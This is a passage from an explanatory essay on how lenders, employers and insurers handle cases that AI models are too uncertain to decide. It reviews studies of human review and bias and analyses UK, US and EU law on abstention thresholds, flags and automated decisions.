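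In the second stage, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Overall accuracy was 74.9 per cent when people saw the AI's estimate and 74.7 per cent when they didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI alone would have scored 73.3 per cent. So people improved accuracy on the uncertain cases, but they could look up the answers, and in the first stage they reported using outside sources for 64 per cent of statements. A loan analyst can't look up whether someone will repay. The benefit also depends on the model. The experiment used GPT-4o, and the researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best mix of people and AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

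### Loan officers, judges and recruiters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and algorithmic underwriting of car loans in a randomised experiment. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come mainly from the harder ones, which a selective system would be more likely to refer to a person. But Khoei (2025) found that automated underwriting of car loans became substantially worse relative to human underwriting during the COVID-19 pandemic, when data became less reliable. Human underwriters may therefore be most useful when conditions have changed since the model was trained.

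Review can also cost the applicant money. According to *Second Opinions*, borrowers whom LendingClub picked at random for staff checks paid significantly higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles. The staff's changes helped to predict default, so the staff had found real risks that the AI missed. But equally risky borrowers whom nobody checked kept their lower rates. If a lender mainly checks people whom its model classifies with low confidence, those people will more often face scrutiny that can raise their rates.

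Better information seems to matter more than a second look at the same data. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists did better when they had contextual information about the patient, but AI predictions did not improve their performance on average.

Reviewers with plenty of other information may also be less swayed by chance differences between models. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models put more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also read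 essays and references, and no score could reject anyone automatically. The study doesn't show whether their decisions were good.

Human review has reduced bias in some cases and increased it in others. Lee and colleagues describe child-protection staff in Pennsylvania whose judgement narrowed a racial gap in investigations from 20 to 9 per cent. They also describe Kentucky judges who were harsher on Black defendants when departing from an algorithm's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on accuracy and fairness.

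In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans. The professionals followed both models to about the same extent. Without AI they favoured women, and with the biased model they favoured men. The fairer model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. Neither model abstained, so the experiment doesn't show how people decide when a model declines to give advice.

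Training may help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

### Hiding an uncertain prediction or flagging it

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling an uncertain prediction when a person makes the final decision. In selective abstention, the software hides the prediction. In what they call selective friction, the reviewer sees it with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, where p is the estimated chance of repaying:

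**H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)**

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. It is 0.97 for the applicant at 0.6 and 0.72 at both 0.2 and 0.8, so a threshold of 0.72 gives the same uncertain region as the lender's original rule.

In the hypothetical credit case, the model is more often uncertain about groups with sparse or biased credit data. If the software hides its uncertain predictions, people in these groups wait longer for a decision, and that decision depends more on which loan officer gets their file, even when they are as creditworthy as everyone else. The officer also loses any information in the prediction. If the software instead shows the prediction and flags it as uncertain, the officer keeps that information, but the result still depends on how the officer responds to the flag.

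| Flagged prediction | Officer's decision | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Refuse | The officer follows a biased model despite the flag |
| Low risk | Refuse | The officer distrusts the flag or the applicant |
| Low risk | Approve | The officer accepts the prediction uncritically and the borrower defaults |
| High risk | Approve | The officer may be correcting the model, or may be favouring people who are already advantaged |

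Sargeant and colleagues find the second row the most troubling, because the applicant would have got the loan if the officer had followed the model. They doubt that officers who overrule the model usually help under-represented applicants, but their cited evidence on "lender overrides" is the study of bail judges. How loan officers respond to flags is therefore less certain than the paper implies.

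### Can a neutral threshold be indirect discrimination?

Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold could break the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though it applies to everyone and doesn't mention race or sex. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. They think the threshold probably doesn't do this, since entropy, the measure of uncertainty, also depends on data quality and how well the model fits, and so is too loosely connected to any one group.

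Indirect discrimination is more plausible. The argument has three steps:

1. The threshold is a "provision, criterion or practice", the Act's term for a rule or way of working that applies to everyone.
2. It puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, because the group's members more often face a slower and less consistent process.
3. The lender can't show that the threshold is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrongful refusals.

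At the third step, a court would ask whether a less discriminatory method would work. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for groups, or flagging predictions instead of hiding them. The applicant's case is stronger if a group's high uncertainty comes from a calibration error the lender could fix.

A lender could reply that human review is a benefit, and Sargeant and colleagues accept that a delay for review isn't harmful in itself. The outcome of the review would then matter. In the example with five reported measures, half of group B's undecided applicants gave up, compared with a fifth of group A's. This difference would help to show a disadvantage.

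Sargeant and colleagues prefer flags on legal grounds because everyone goes through the same process and the officer still sees the prediction. But they admit that flags may not lead to better decisions, and that a flag could be unlawful if it made officers refuse more people from one group. The fact-checking experiment weakly supports flags, since hiding the AI's uncertain estimates brought no measurable gain. The clinicians, however, did somewhat better when the software hid predictions that were mostly wrong. Sargeant and colleagues believe theirs is the first legal analysis of these designs under UK law, so a court may disagree with it.

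Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, firms may let software make most decisions alone if they tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so firms have a reason to add a reviewer who simply agrees with the model. A reviewer who does exercise judgement may introduce bias that breaches the Equality Act. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that firms record each prediction's uncertainty and the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing.

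### Refused, incomplete or withdrawn in the United States

American credit law gives some protection to applicants whose cases are undecided, mainly through deadlines. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she didn't reach the required score isn't specific enough. The regulation's sample form lists "No credit file" as a reason, so a migrant refused for that reason can find out why.

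An applicant whose file is incomplete has weaker rights. The lender can send her a list of what is missing and a reasonable deadline. If she doesn't reply in time, the lender doesn't have to send further notice or give reasons. An application isn't complete until the lender has any extra information it requested from her, so a request for payslips can delay the 30-day deadline for a decision. The lender also doesn't have to send a notice if she expressly withdraws. If she accepts a smaller loan than she asked for, the regulation doesn't treat that as a refusal.

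In the earlier example, staff later declined 18 of the 60 undecided applicants in group B, and another 30 gave up. The 18 who were declined would have a right to know why. Most of the 30 who gave up would get a list of missing documents at best, although none of them got a loan either. Federal law places no similar general duty on employers, so the accountant ranked 90th may never hear anything.

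### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

Disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without good reason. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule effective 21 July 2026, removed disparate impact from the regulation. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency had never before taken the position that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it.

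The regulator bases its argument on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race and sex. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) summarises the agency's view that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* notes the industry's support. The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, thinks the rule could reduce banks' compliance and litigation risk. The National Consumer Law Center criticises the rule in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

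This change matters for applicants the model leaves undecided because a confidence threshold is a neutral practice, so they can usually challenge only its effects. If courts accept the CFPB's reading, a credit card applicant in group B could not use ECOA to challenge the 60 per cent abstention rate unless she showed that the lender treated her differently because of her group. A lender that deliberately lowered the model's confidence for that group would still break the law.

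Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may disagree with the agency. The rule leaves other laws in place. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Federal employment law explicitly allows them, although an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give them low priority. Individuals can still sue, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have done.

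### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

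A German woman's case extended this protection to credit scores. A bank had refused her a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

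The ruling is less helpful to an applicant whose case actually goes to an analyst. If the analyst decides for herself, the decision isn't solely automated, however long the applicant waits. The accountant whose CV nobody reads has a better argument, since only software has assessed her, but the employer could reply that it never made a decision about her. Automatically refusing someone for having no credit file can fall under Article 22 even without a score, because a computer applying a fixed rule is also automated processing.

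The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further for most consumer loans, though not for mortgages. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. A consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, even if a person took part. She can then obtain an explanation and ask for a review. But the lender has to tell her about the automated processing and her right to human review only when it rejects her, so an applicant still waiting for a decision may not know that she can ask.

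### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes as high-risk most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Travel insurance isn't on the list. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.

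Suppliers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias and design systems that people can oversee. Lenders, employers and insurers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what a good reviewer needs, but the Act sets no deadline for reviewing an uncertain case and doesn't specifically require anyone to report how often a system abstains on each group. Lenders and life and health insurers, unlike most private employers, will also have to assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

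The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but this too depends on a "decision" that significantly affects them. Software that only applies rules written entirely by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. An employer's six-month gap filter could therefore be exempt from the Act's duties, even though they would apply to a model that gave an uncertain result for the same applicant.

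*Better Together*, a legal article on the Act, describes correcting bias as one purpose of human oversight. Drawing on the experiment that Gaudeul and colleagues ran for the European Commission, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight by individuals is not enough. It calls for clear guidance on when to override the AI, and for continuous monitoring of the results.

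### Correcting a gap without using group membership

Several of the remedies described earlier require knowing which group an applicant belongs to. Suppose the lender decides cases in group A immediately when confidence is at least 0.8, but lowers the threshold to 0.65 for group B so that fewer of its members have to wait. An applicant in group B with a 0.7 chance of repaying now gets an immediate loan, while one in group A with the same chance goes to an analyst. If the chance is 0.3, the applicant in group B is refused immediately and the one in group A gets a review. The group A applicant who had to wait while the other got a loan, and the group B applicant who was refused without a review, could both complain that the lender treated them worse because of their group.

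If the groups are defined by race or sex, American law makes this very risky. ECOA prohibits treating credit applicants differently on those grounds, and outside mortgages, lenders generally can't ask applicants their race. Since 1991, federal employment law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. The CFPB's new rule also narrows an exception for special credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that for-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies.

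UK law has a similar conflict. Sargeant and colleagues list separate thresholds as a less discriminatory alternative, but the Equality Act allows almost no defence for direct discrimination. A lender that adopted separate thresholds to avoid an indirect discrimination claim could face a claim for direct discrimination.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments extend the EU legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases. This may let a lender measure group coverage or train a better model, but it doesn't permit different thresholds for different groups. Methods that need group labels only in training therefore carry less legal risk than those that need them for each decision.

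A lender can also change the fallback for everyone, for example by answering every referred case within 14 days. It would not need to know anyone's group, and group B would probably gain most because its members currently wait longest.
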